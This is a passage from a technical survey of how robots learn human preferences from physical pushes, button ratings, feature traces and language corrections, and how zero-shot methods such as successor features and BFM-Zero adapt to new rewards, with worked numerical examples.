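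With one weight, scaled so that raising it by 1 raises its feature total by 1, the step size *K* is *P*/(*P* + *N*), where *P* is the uncertainty about the weight and *N* is the noise in people's corrections. If both are 1, the first correction has a step size of 0.5. The uncertainty then drops to 0.5, and the next step size is 0.33. With the same noise but an uncertainty of only 0.01, the step size is about 0.01. If the robot in the cup example had low uncertainty about the length weight and high uncertainty about the laptop weight, one push would change mostly the laptop weight, even without a rule that allows only one weight to change.

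The robot can also use its uncertainty to choose where to ask for help. If the laptop sits far from the robot's path, no ordinary push will change the laptop's exposure, so the robot learns nothing about how much weight to give it. Losey and O'Malley had the robot select the starting positions or virtual scenes that would reduce its uncertainty the most. After people stop correcting it, the robot can plan cautiously by considering several plausible sets of weights and preparing for a bad one. For example, a robot that is unsure whether it may cross a table goes around it.

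In simulated teaching, the filter learned faster than the older rule, which applied a single step size to all the weights. Choosing the scenes helped most when the robot's estimate of one weight was already precise and its estimate of another was uncertain. The simulated people did not fit the filter's assumption about random noise, which makes the result more convincing, but no real people took part.

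### Several pushes with one purpose

The assumption that pushes are independent fails when a person can't fix everything at once. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two arms carrying a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. The person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the right side also stretches or squeezes the bag, and pushing the second restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push on its own infers that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

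Their method scores the pushes together. For each candidate θ, it adds up the reward of the path after every push, counting recent ones more, and subtracts the total effort:

$$D(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \beta^{K-i} R(\xi_H^{i}; \theta) - \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert a_H^{i}\rVert^2$$

Here *K* is the number of pushes, *a* the force of each push, and β and γ are preset constants. The robot then compares this score with the best score that any sequence of *K* pushes could have achieved under the same θ. If even the best sequence would have had to squeeze the bag briefly, a brief squeeze counts little against a θ that protects the bag.

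Nine people corrected a real pair of arms by pushing them. The robot had to identify the right reward from three candidates, so guessing would have been right a third of the time. It chose correctly 82 per cent of the time when it considered the pushes as a sequence, 53 per cent when it waited for the last push and looked only at the final path, and 31 per cent when it treated the pushes as independent. When people corrected a single simulated robot, though, looking only at the final path worked about as well as considering the sequence. Considering the sequence is therefore worthwhile mainly when one push has to undo another's side effects.

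Finding the best possible sequence is slow, so Li and colleagues do it in advance for a sample of candidate weights. The robot can then respond during the task, but it can only choose among those weights.

### Using only the direction of a push

The 2017 rule requires each correction to leave the robot with a better path than before, which gets harder as the robot improves. Suppose the reward falls with the square of the distance from the ideal path. If the arm is 10 centimetres off, any push of less than 20 centimetres in the right direction helps. Once the arm is 2 centimetres off, a push of more than 4 centimetres makes the path worse, and the robot learns from the overshoot as if it were intended.

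*Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a push's direction and ignores its size. Each push rules out part of the range of possible weights. Suppose the length weight is fixed at 1, the right laptop weight is 1.2, and the robot starts with a range of 0 to 4 for the laptop weight. The robot tries 2 and keeps too far from the laptop. The person nudges it closer, and the range becomes 0 to 2. It tries 1, the person nudges it away, and the range becomes 1 to 2. It then tries 1.5, the person nudges it closer, and the range becomes 1 to 1.5. With several weights, each push defines a plane through the current guess, and the robot discards all the candidate weights on one side of that plane.

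In a simulated comparison, the older rule was sensitive to the size of the corrections. It learned fastest with the largest of three sizes but became unstable after about 30 corrections, and it was stable but slow with corrections about a third smaller. The directional method found the right weights in every case. Jin and colleagues also report more successes with fewer corrections when people taught simulated robots through a keyboard.

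The method never widens the range of weights it considers, so one push in the wrong direction can permanently exclude the correct weights. Jin and colleagues reduce this risk by averaging several pushes before each update. The robot also restarts its motion after an update, so the new reward takes effect only on the next attempt.

### Learning a better update rule

A clumsy push can also make the 2017 rule move the robot's weights further from the right ones. In the cup example, suppose the right cost weights are (1, 1). The robot starts with weights of (1, 0.2), a distance of 0.8 away, and the push to path B moves them to (0.8, 0.6), a distance of 0.45. If the person had pushed in the right direction but swung the arm so wide that the path grew by 1.6 metres, the new weights would have been (0.2, 0.6), a distance of 0.89 and further away than at the start.

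*StROL* (Mehta, Meng, Bajcsy and Losey, 2024) treats learning from corrections as a stability problem. The robot's estimated reward weights change with each update and should settle at the correct weights. If every update brings them closer to the correct weights, the estimate converges. StROL adds a learned term to the robot's original update rule so that a wider range of corrections leads to the correct weights. This term is trained before deployment on simulated people whose corrections are noisy or biased. Mehta and colleagues report more accurate estimates and lower regret in simulations and in a user study. The learned term can compensate for errors like those in its training, but it may help little when a person errs in other ways.

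### Combining pushes with demonstrations and rankings

All the methods above start from a fixed list of features. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* replaces the weighted sum with a neural network that scores states directly. A person can give demonstrations, make corrections or rank two of the robot's attempts. Mehta and Losey convert all three into comparisons between paths. The network gives path *a* a probability of being better than path *b* of

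$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{R(a)}}{e^{R(a)} + e^{R(b)}}.$$

The reward network should score a corrected segment higher than both the robot's original segment and slightly disturbed copies of the corrected one. If the corrected segment scores −0.2 and the original −0.5, the probability that the corrected segment is better is only 57 per cent, and training widens the gap between the scores. The robot retrains three such networks after each input and runs a trajectory optimiser on their combined score. When the networks rank two paths differently, the robot can show both to the person and ask which is better.

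The mixture helps because a demonstration outlines the whole task and a correction refines one part of it. In simulations that gave every method six inputs, two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings led to lower regret than six inputs of one kind or three each of two kinds. The mixture did about as well as a Bayesian method that was given all the relevant features in advance. This suggests that a robot can sometimes do without a feature list. Without one, however, there are no feature weights for a person to read and adjust by hand.

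### Approval instead of force

People can also correct a robot without touching it, by pressing one button for "good" and another for "bad". This works for robots that are dangerous or impossible to push. But a rating gives less information than a push, because "bad" doesn't show which way the cup should have gone. Two well-known methods use these ratings differently.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER. It learns a function *Ĥ*(*s*, *a*) that predicts how a person would rate action *a* in state *s*, and the robot takes the action with the highest predicted rating:

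$$a = \arg\max_{a} \hat{H}(s, a)$$

The robot chooses greedily, taking the action with the highest predicted rating without adding up the ratings it expects later. Knox and Stone reason that a person rating an action has already considered its consequences. If someone disapproves as the arm turns towards the laptop, the robot doesn't need a planner to work out that the turn leads to trouble. New ratings can therefore change the robot's behaviour as soon as they change its predictions. In Knox and Stone's experiments, people without special training taught a program to play Tetris without writing a reward function.

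A rating arrives after the action that prompted it, and by then the robot may be doing something else. TAMER shares the credit among earlier steps, using a probability distribution *f* over the person's delay. A step that ran from time *t*₁ to *t*₂ receives, for a rating at time *t*, the share

$$c = \int_{t - t_2}^{t - t_1} f(d)\, \mathrm{d}d.$$

Suppose any delay between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds is equally likely, each step lasts 0.3 seconds, and the person presses "bad" 1.5 seconds into the carry. The cause must then lie in the 0.6-second window between 0.7 and 1.3 seconds. The step from 0.6 to 0.9 covers 0.2 seconds of this window, so it gets a third of the credit. The next step gets half, and the step from 1.2 to 1.5 gets a sixth. TAMER adjusts its predictions for the three steps in these proportions. If the assumed delays don't match the person's real ones, TAMER assigns the credit to the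 wrong actions.

TAMER treats a rating as a fixed property of the action. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) presents evidence that people also base their ratings on how well the learner has been doing. They praise a mediocre action from a beginner and criticise the same action once the learner usually does better.

The three paths for the cup show how this can happen. With weights of 1 on length and exposure, the rewards are −1.80 for path A, −1.45 for path C and −1.40 for path B. If the robot takes A nine times in ten and C otherwise, its average reward is −1.765. C is 0.315 better than that average, so the person approves of it. If the robot later takes B nine times in ten and C otherwise, the average is −1.405. C is now 0.045 worse than average, so the person disapproves of it. TAMER would have to fit both ratings of C with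 one prediction.

MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH, reads the rating as a comment on the current policy. The comparison with "usual" is the advantage that the practice methods in an earlier section compute from rewards. In COACH the person supplies it directly, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters ψ by

$$\Delta\psi = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(a \mid s),$$

where *f* is now the rating, such as +1 or −1. Approval makes the action more probable and disapproval makes it less so. COACH also has to allow for the person's delay, and it applies each rating to an earlier action by assuming a fixed lag. The researchers used it to teach several behaviours to a physical robot.

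COACH trains the policy directly and keeps no separate model of what the person wants. If the robot gets a new arm or planner, the person has to teach it again, whereas a reward weight on time above the laptop, learned from a push, would still apply. TAMER does keep a model, but it predicts approval of particular actions, so it too may be of little use to a robot with different motors. However, neither method requires anyone to decide beforehand to measure time above the laptop.

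## What happens when the robot's reward has no term for what the person wants?

A robot can learn from a push by changing its reward weights only if one of its features measures what the person cares about. If none does, the robot changes its weights anyway, and the new weights are usually wrong. Engineers can't list in advance everything that matters in someone's kitchen, so the robot needs a way to detect that a feature is missing and acquire it.

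### A push that the features can't describe

Suppose the robot's reward for carrying the cup has two features, the length of the path and the cup's average height above the table, each with a cost weight of 1. The robot goes straight over the laptop. The person pushes the arm sideways, and the cup also rises a little, so the new path is 0.4 metres longer and 0.1 metres higher. With a step size of 0.5, the standard correction update gives

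$$(1,\ 1) - 0.5 \times (0.4,\ 0.1) = (0.8,\ 0.95).$$

The planned path still crosses the laptop, because a sideways detour adds length without reducing height. The person pushes again. If every push changes the features by the same amounts, the weights after four pushes are 0.2 for length and 0.8 for height. The planner now penalizes height four times as heavily as length, so the robot takes a longer path to carry the cup lower. The cup still crosses the laptop, but closer to the keyboard. After six pushes the length weight is negative, and the planner scores long paths better than short ones.

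Storing an uncertainty with each weight doesn't help, because in the Kalman filter described earlier the uncertainty falls after a push whether or not the push makes sense. It would keep falling even as these weights got worse. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, point out that such methods compare the robot's hypotheses with each other without testing whether any is correct. They showed the effect on an arm whose only adjustable feature was the cup's distance from the table. When a person pushed the arm to keep the cup upright, the standard update learned false weights for table distance, and the arm's path began to oscillate.

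### Estimating whether any weights fit

Their remedy adds one number, β, for how closely the person's behaviour follows the robot's model of it. For a complete demonstration ξ, the model is

$$P(\xi \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\xi)}}{\int e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\bar\xi)}\, d\bar\xi}.$$

With β at 0, the person picks paths at random. With a very large β, they always pick the cheapest one. Most earlier methods fix β in advance, whereas here the robot infers it together with the weights θ. (The weights have to keep a fixed overall size, because doubling them and halving β would give the same probabilities.)

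Suppose the person chooses the 1.4-metre path B over the 1.0-metre path A. If the robot's reward function includes only length, this choice has a probability of 50 per cent at β = 0 and 2 per cent at β = 10, so it is best explained as random. If the reward function also includes laptop exposure and puts all the weight on it, the probability at β = 10 is above 99.9 per cent. An estimate of β that stays low under every setting of the weights therefore suggests that the reward function is missing a feature.

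This calculation is too slow during a push, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. The robot works out *u\**, the smallest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push *u*:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here *k* is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ sets how much people mind the effort. The idea is that someone who wants to change a known feature will push in roughly the most efficient direction.

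Suppose the robot knows only about height. A person pushes down with 10 newtons and accidentally sideways with 1, so the squared force is 101. The smallest push with the same effect on height has a squared force of 100, and the difference is 1. If the person instead pushes sideways with 10 newtons and down with 1, the squared force is again 101, but the smallest equivalent push has a squared force of 1. The difference is 100, so the robot's confidence is a hundred times lower. (The real method works with torques at the arm's joints.)

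The robot then converts this confidence into a probability *p* that its features explain the push. To calibrate the conversion, the researchers recorded pushes from twelve people whose purpose they knew. The update becomes

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^{t} - \alpha\, p\, \big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big),$$

where ξ_R is the robot's path and ξ_H the path that the push implies. With *p* = 1 this is the standard update for a cost. With *p* = 0.1, the four pushes in the first example would have lowered the length weight from 1 to only 0.92.

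In a user study, twelve people corrected a real arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature in half of the tasks. When it did not, the confidence-weighted update left the arm's path significantly closer to the ideal one, and the weights shifted less. When it did, the two updates did not differ significantly. With the confidence-weighted update, participants noticed less unintended learning but did not rate the robot as better at completing or understanding the task, and a robot that disregards a push still carries the cup the wrong way.

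The method can also fail to detect that a feature is missing. Twelve people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their bodies, a distance the robot did not measure. From one starting position, the robot's confidence was low, as it should have been. From another, some of the paths also kept clear of the laptop, and one of them made the robot highly confident that the person was protecting the laptop.

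The opposite error occurred when people demonstrated keeping the cup near the table. The robot had that feature, but its ideal path dropped to the table at once, while most people lowered the cup gradually. One demonstration left the robot unsure of the weights, although all twelve together indicated the right ones. Varied input reduces both errors, but one or two pushes provide little variety. Adding more features makes the first error more likely, because some combination of them will fit almost any single push.

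### Teaching the feature by moving the arm

Once the robot has noticed that its reward is missing a term, it can ask the person to teach it that term. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method of the same name (FERL), in which the person gives *feature traces*. For each trace, the person guides the arm from a position where the missing quantity is strong, for example directly above the laptop, to one where it is absent. The person normally doesn't have to give any numbers.

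A small network φ, with two layers of 64 units, learns the feature from these traces. For two states *s* and *s′* on the same trace, the network gives the probability that the earlier one has the higher value. It uses the formula that Mehta and Losey use to compare two paths, with the feature values φ(*s*) and φ(*s′*) in place of the rewards.

Training raises this probability for every pair in which *s* comes before *s′*. It also pulls the starting values of all the traces together, and does the same for the final values, because otherwise each trace could have its own scale. A trace of 39 states, the average length in the experiments, contains 741 pairs, so ten traces yield more than 7,000 comparisons. These comparisons are far from independent, but the network still learns much more from them than it would from ten labels.

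The researchers trained for 100 passes over the comparisons, or roughly 25,000 updates for ten traces. They don't report the training time, but at a millisecond per update it would be about 25 seconds, and giving the traces would probably take longer. The robot therefore has to interrupt its carrying task to learn a new feature.

After training, the robot adds the feature to its reward with a weight of zero and reinterprets the push that started the process. If we ignore height and assume the new feature matches time above the laptop, the push from path A to path B reduced that time by 0.8 seconds, so a step size of 0.5 gives a new weight of 0.4. Path A then has a cost of 1.32 and path B a cost of 1.40, so the robot still crosses the laptop. A second push raises the weight to 0.8 and changes the path. The robot learns the feature from the traces, but it still needs pushes or demonstrations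 to learn the feature's weight.

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) taught a real arm several features this way. Four traces were enough for distance from the table or the laptop, but a feature that covered the space above and between two objects needed more. The networks also learned accidental correlations when they received both positions and orientations, so the researchers gave them one or the other. An automatic rule for choosing between the two was right about 85 per cent of the time.

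The main baseline was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network learned the reward from demonstrations and the arm's raw state. FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data tested, even though the average demonstration contained more states than the average trace. Many rewards can fit the same demonstrations, and a flexible network can represent more of them.

Twelve people then taught three features to a simulated arm, using a mouse and ten traces per feature. The features they taught were much closer to an expert's than to those of untrained networks. However, all twelve had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. Someone who pushes a robot arm away may not know exactly what was wrong. Bobu and colleagues also acknowledge that people might not know how to trace something as abstract as comfort.

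The robot may also have the right feature but have learned it badly. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that learned about a laptop while a vase stood on it. If the laptop later moves and the vase stays, the robot can't tell which object its feature belongs to. FERL would treat the feature as missing and learn another one, and over time the robot could collect many overlapping features. Lourenço and colleagues instead use corrections near the object to work out which feature depends on it, then extend that feature's training data to cover the new arrangement.

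### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Guiding the arm also leaves some doubt about which object the robot should avoid. Suppose a second cup stands beside the laptop, and the robot is free to pass over that cup. Every trace that leads the arm away from the laptop also leads it away from the cup, so the traces fit "avoid the laptop" and "avoid the cup" equally well.

FERRET, a method Ngui and colleagues published in October 2026, addresses this problem by keeping the robot's motion fixed while the person edits the scene until that motion is acceptable. Suppose the gripper passes 5 centimetres from the centre of the laptop and 20 from the cup. Moving the arm might change these distances to 45 and 50. Moving the laptop instead increases its distance to 45 but leaves the cup's distance and the arm's posture, height and path length unchanged, so only the laptop can explain the edit.

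The network must be able to use the evidence in the traces. The researchers compared FERL's original network with three new ones. All four learned to avoid the area around both objects from traces that moved the arm, but only the "Relational" model came close to the true feature from traces that moved the laptop. This model scores each object separately, using the gripper's position relative to the object and the object's outline, type and properties, and then combines the scores with a soft maximum. Because it uses relative positions, moving the laptop left gives it the same information as moving the gripper right.

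The other two new models were graph networks, which receive the objects' positions and corners and have to learn the relations from these. They marked too wide an area as bad, but they did better on a condition such as "avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup", where they made almost no error for the closed cup.

These results come from traces the researchers made themselves. They did no user study, so it is unknown whether ordinary users would edit the scene in useful ways, or would know when to move the laptop and when to move the arm. Someone also has to enter by hand each object's type and whether it is open or fragile.

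### Features from pretrained models

A person who says "keep it away from my laptop" has named the missing feature. Some of the planning systems described earlier use language models to write new cost terms from such instructions, so it may seem that people no longer need to teach features.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) gives good evidence for part of this view. Its method, FLEX, uses GPT-4o to process a spoken correction in three steps. The model first checks whether the existing features cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. It then checks whether the person meant something broader, so that "laptop" might become "electronic devices". Finally, it removes the features it classifies as irrelevant. The robot learns weights for the edited list of features from demonstrations.

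The researchers tested FLEX in a grid world, on a simulated arm, and on a real robot with corrections and demonstrations from real people. They report that it consistently achieved higher reward than the alternatives. One alternative could only add features. On a scale from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best, it scored 1.00 in a grid-world test where adding a feature was enough, but 0.59 where the robot had to broaden an existing one. Another alternative, which started with an exhaustive list of features and had the language model delete the irrelevant ones, also did worse than FLEX. This suggests that generating many features in advance works less well than choosing them in response to a complaint.

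The broadening step is a guess about what the person meant. Someone who wants coffee kept away from a laptop probably wants it kept away from a phone too, but may not mind if it passes over an old calculator. The code is also limited to the information that the robot's sensors and object descriptions provide. If the robot can't detect whether a cup has a lid, a correctly written feature for open cups will not work.

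FLEX also takes no weights from language, so the robot still has to learn how much each feature matters. Each new feature makes this harder because it adds a weight that the demonstrations may not determine. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) names language models as one possible source of features, but it assumes that the robot already has a list of candidates and studies how to ask about the features that the person's teaching has left unclear.

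*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) proposes a way to find those features. If a person cares about something and demonstrates it well, it should vary little between demonstrations. Suppose the cup's tilt stays within 2 degrees in five demonstrations, while its distance from the laptop ranges from 5 to 60 centimetres. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been concentrating on the tilt. The robot explains in words that it is unsure about the laptop and asks for demonstrations that deal with it. In simulation and in a user study with a real arm, these requests recovered the reward significantly better than random requests or passively collected demonstrations. But the test can only check features already on the list, so it can't reveal one that nobody has supplied.

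Some preferences are also easier to demonstrate than to describe. One of FERL's test features kept the arm away from a person, with three times as much clearance in front of the body as at the sides. From "Don't come so close to me," a language model can infer that the robot should measure its distance to the person, but not the shape of the space they want. With ten traces, FERL recovered most of that shape.

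## Can one trained policy serve rewards it was never trained on?

A planning robot can act on a revised reward at its next cycle, but it has to keep searching through possible movements while it operates. *Zero-shot reinforcement learning* moves most of that computation into training. The robot learns a large family of behaviours before anyone supplies a reward, and a short calculation then picks the behaviour that suits the reward. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, use the term for methods that adapt without updating their networks, whether or not the resulting behaviour is the best possible.

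### Storing totals instead of values

Suppose a robot spends the morning carrying cups across the table with the laptop on it. Its reward depends on how many cups it delivers and how many seconds they spend above the laptop. The robot has learned two policies. Policy 1 is quick and delivers 10 cups with 4 seconds above the laptop, while policy 2 delivers 6 cups with 1 second.

| Reward weights (cups, seconds) | Policy 1, totals (10, 4) | Policy 2, totals (6, 1) | Better policy |
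|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 1 |
| (1, −2) | 10 − 8 = 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 2 |

The weight on cups stays the same, so the choice changes after two new multiplications, one for each policy's exposure. Policy 1 delivers four more cups but adds three more seconds of exposure, so the other policy becomes better once the penalty per second exceeds 4/3.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, turned this arithmetic into a general method. For a policy π, the *successor features* Ψ are the expected discounted totals of each feature:

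$$\Psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \theta \cdot \Psi^{\pi}(s,a).$$

φ is the list of feature values at each step, θ is the list of weights, and *Q* is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and following π afterwards. The second equation holds because adding up weighted features gives the same answer as weighting their totals.

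This fixes the outdated value function. When the laptop weight rose, the arm was halfway along path A and its stored value became wrong. If it had instead stored its remaining totals, 0.5 metres and 0.4 seconds of exposure, it could have computed the new value at once.

The robot learns the totals as it would learn any value function, by treating each feature as a reward. With two features, it learns two value functions for every policy. Changing the weights does not change the totals, but a heavier cup or a new gripper may, and the robot would then have to relearn them.

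### Switching between stored policies

The robot doesn't have to follow one stored policy from start to finish. *Generalised policy improvement* reconsiders the choice at every step:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a}\, \max_{i}\ \theta \cdot \Psi^{\pi_i}(s, a).$$

For each available action, the robot computes how well it would do if it took that action now and then followed one of the stored policies. It takes the action with the best result and repeats the calculation in the next state.

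Suppose the cup has to cross two tables, and only the first has a laptop on it. One stored policy goes straight across both tables, travelling 2.0 metres with 0.8 seconds of exposure. The other makes a detour on both, travelling 2.8 metres with no exposure. With cost weights of 1 on length and 2 on exposure, the straight policy costs 3.6 and the detour policy 2.8, so the robot starts with the detour. At the second table, going straight would add 1.0 to the cost and the detour would add 1.4, so the robot switches to the straight policy. Its total cost is 2.4, less than that of either stored policy alone.

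Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is never worse than the best stored policy, except for a shortfall caused by errors in the stored values. If every stored value is within ε of the truth, the shortfall is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, it can be as large as 2.

The robot can still miss the best behaviour, because each calculation assumes that after the next action the robot will follow a single stored policy. Suppose one policy opens a drawer and then stops, another reaches for a spoon inside it, and a new reward is given for holding the spoon. Opening the drawer and then reaching would get the reward, but opening takes many steps. After the first small pull, the opening policy would never grasp anything, and the reaching policy would hit the front of the drawer. Neither forecast includes holding the spoon, so the robot has no reason to start pulling.

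A second guarantee from Barreto and colleagues limits how much the robot can lose this way. If the robot has stored the best policies for weights θ₁, θ₂ and so on, its loss under new weights θ is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\, \min_j \lVert \theta - \theta_j \rVert + \epsilon\Big),$$

where φ_max is the largest possible size of the feature list. With γ = 0.9, no estimation error, and features and weights of size 1 at most, the highest possible return is 10. If the nearest trained weights are 0.1 away, the robot loses at most 2. At a distance of 0.5 the limit is 10, and the guarantee is nearly worthless. A robot that has practised with laptop weights of 0.2 and 0.4 may therefore need another stored policy before it can handle a weight of 5.

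In a simulated test, an agent moved through four rooms and collected or avoided three kinds of object, whose rewards changed across 250 tasks. With successor features, its average return was more than double that of another method that reused old policies, and that method did about twice as well as ordinary Q-learning. A simulated two-jointed arm that trained on 4 target positions also improved at reaching 8 others. The researchers helped it by using the distances to all 12 targets as its features, which specified in advance what the new rewards would measure.

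### Forecasting visits to every state

Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, wanted to do without such a list. Their starting point is the *successor measure* *M*, which records how often a policy will visit each state in future, with later visits discounted. Once the robot knows this, the value of an action under any reward is a sum over states:

$$Q^{\pi}_r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s,a,s')\, r(s').$$

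A robot arm has far too many states for a table of *M*, so Touati and Ollivier approximate it with two networks. The *forward* network *F* takes the present state, an action and a *task vector* *z*. It outputs a short list of numbers that summarises where the robot will go if it takes the action and then follows the policy for *z*. The *backward* network *B* takes a possible future state and outputs a list of the same length, which summarises the ways of reaching that state. Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up gives the forecast:

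$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx \big(F(s,a,z) \cdot B(s')\big)\,\rho(s'),$$

where ρ(*s′*) is the share of the stored training data that consists of state *s′*. Putting this into the sum for *Q*, and moving *F* outside because it doesn't depend on *s′*, leaves

$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z) \cdot z_r, \qquad z_r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(s_i)\, B(s_i).$$

The robot turns a new reward into a task vector by scoring *N* stored states, multiplying each score by that state's backward list, and averaging. The policy for a vector *z* takes the action with the highest *F* · *z*. When *z* is the new reward's task vector, *z_r*, *F* · *z* equals the policy's value under that reward. The policy then takes the best action according to its own value function, which is the condition for an optimal policy. Touati and Ollivier prove that perfectly trained networks would therefore give the best policy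 for every bounded reward.

A tiny version with lists of two numbers shows the calculation. The robot has stored four states in equal proportion. For the cup at the far side of the table, *B* gives (2, 0), and for the cup above the laptop it gives (1, 2). The other two states earn no reward. If the far side earns 1 and the laptop costs 0.2, the task vector is

$$z = \tfrac{1}{4}\big[(2,0) - 0.2 \times (1,2)\big] = (0.45,\ -0.1).$$

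Suppose *F* gives (4, 2) for going straight and (3, 0.5) for turning aside. Going straight scores 1.6 and turning aside 1.3. If the laptop penalty rises to 1, the vector becomes (0.25, −0.5), the scores become 0 and 0.5, and the robot turns aside. The same numbers contain the forecasts of visits. For the laptop, *F* · *B* is 8 when going straight and 4 when turning aside. Each stored state makes up a quarter of the data, so the robot expects two discounted visits in one case and one in the other. (*F* also takes *z* as an input and would change somewhat, but the example holds it fixed.)

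Training needs no rewards. The algorithm takes a recorded step from *s* to *s′*, an unrelated stored state *s⁺* and a random task vector, and reduces

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s^+) - \gamma\,\bar F(s',a',z)\cdot \bar B(s^+)\big)^2\Big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s')\big].$$

The bars mark network copies that stay fixed during the update, and *a′* is the action the policy for *z* would take next. The squared term makes the forecast from this step agree with the discounted forecast from the next step. The other term raises the forecast for the state the robot reached.

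Some rewards don't need the average. To reach one state and avoid another, the robot can use *B*(goal) − λ*B*(forbidden), where λ sets the penalty. Touati and Ollivier tested this in simulated mazes, on a simulated arm and in the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*. They added forbidden places after training and show example paths that go around them to the goal. If a reward has no formula and only a person can score a state, the process takes longer because the robot must first collect enough scored states to average.

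The method tends to represent broad patterns better than fine detail. In a maze, an agent using lists of 25 numbers often stopped right beside its goal. A robot with the same weakness might keep a cup out of the laptop's half of the table but ignore a preference for 3 centimetres of clearance.

### BFM-Zero on a real humanoid

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) brought this approach to a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The paper extended a method that *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) had developed for a simulated body. The policy receives recent readings from the robot's joints and motion sensors, along with a task vector of 256 numbers, and outputs joint targets 50 times a second. It trained in 1,024 parallel simulations for about 192 million steps, the equivalent of 44 days of continuous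 movement. The simulator varied the robot's mass, floor friction and other physical properties so that the policy would cope with a real body that matched none of the simulations exactly.

Li and colleagues added two terms to the policy's training objective. One rewards movements that resemble 2.4 hours of human motion recordings, and the other penalises problems such as slipping feet and joints near their limits. The resemblance score also depends on the task vector, but no vector removes either term. Revising the reward therefore can't switch off the penalty on slipping, and the robot may avoid a useful posture unlike anything in the recordings.

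The rewards tried on the real G1 fell into three families. Locomotion rewards specify how fast the robot should move and turn, arm rewards specify the height of the wrists, and pelvis rewards make it sit, crouch or move in a low stance. Rewards can also be added together. Because the task vector is an average of rewards multiplied by backward lists, the vector for a sum of two rewards is the sum of their vectors. When given one such combination, the robot walked backwards with raised arms.

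For these real-robot reward results, Li and colleagues show selected behaviours but give no returns or success rates. They measured the real robot's performance only when it imitated recorded motions. Its error averaged 1.14 over six motions, compared with 0.80 in a simulation with varied physics.

The simulated results for rewards are less encouraging. Li and colleagues tested 24 rewards, each worth between 0 and 1 per step for 500 steps. The maximum score is 500, although a robot that has to sit down first can't quite reach it. An idealised model, which knew the full simulated state and faced no variation in the physics, averaged 299.3. The deployable model averaged 221.9, which is 26 per cent less. It was only 2 per cent worse at imitating motions and 11 per cent worse at holding poses. Li and colleagues attribute part of the difference to sparse rewards, which give little or nothing for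 a near miss.

Li and colleagues also suspect the calculation of the task vector. The robot computes it from a random sample of stored states, so repeating the calculation gives a slightly different vector and sometimes a different behaviour. The results were fairly consistent for a slow walk, but a few of the vectors for standing still led to very poor performance. They think the varied physics in training made the stored states noisier and a small sample less reliable. They used 400,000 states, but if only one in 10,000 earned any reward, about 40 would determine the vector.

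This variation can be harmless. One reward for raising the arms produced several ways of raising them on the real robot, all consistent with the reward. But an engineer who recomputes the vector after a small revision to the reward can't assume that the rest of the behaviour will stay the same. A sensible precaution would be to compute several vectors and try each in simulation first.

The choice of stored states also affects how well the inferred policies perform. They did better on average with states from the human recordings, especially at ordinary walking. The exceptions were turning on the spot, crouching and moving in a low stance, which the recordings covered less well and where states from the robot's own simulated practice gave better results.

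### Searching for a better task vector

When the average gives a poor vector, another vector may still select a good policy from the family. Li and colleagues tested this by having the G1 balance on one leg with a 4-kilogram weight on its torso. With the original task vector, the robot became unstable and hit something in its surroundings within 5 seconds. They then used the cross-entropy method to find a vector that kept the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds, without changing the networks.

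The search ran its trials in a simulator, so it needed a reward for the task and a simulation of the loaded robot. This adaptation is quick but not instant. The test also changed the robot's body rather than what the person wanted, so it is only indirect evidence about reward revision.

A comparison of task vectors of different lengths gives more direct evidence. The average return over the simulated rewards was 213.8 with vectors of 32 numbers, 307.4 with 512, and 252.4 with 1,024. On selected tasks where the largest model had done badly, searching for a better vector made it perform as well as the smaller models or better. The largest model already had the necessary behaviours, but the averaging formula had not produced the right vectors to select them.

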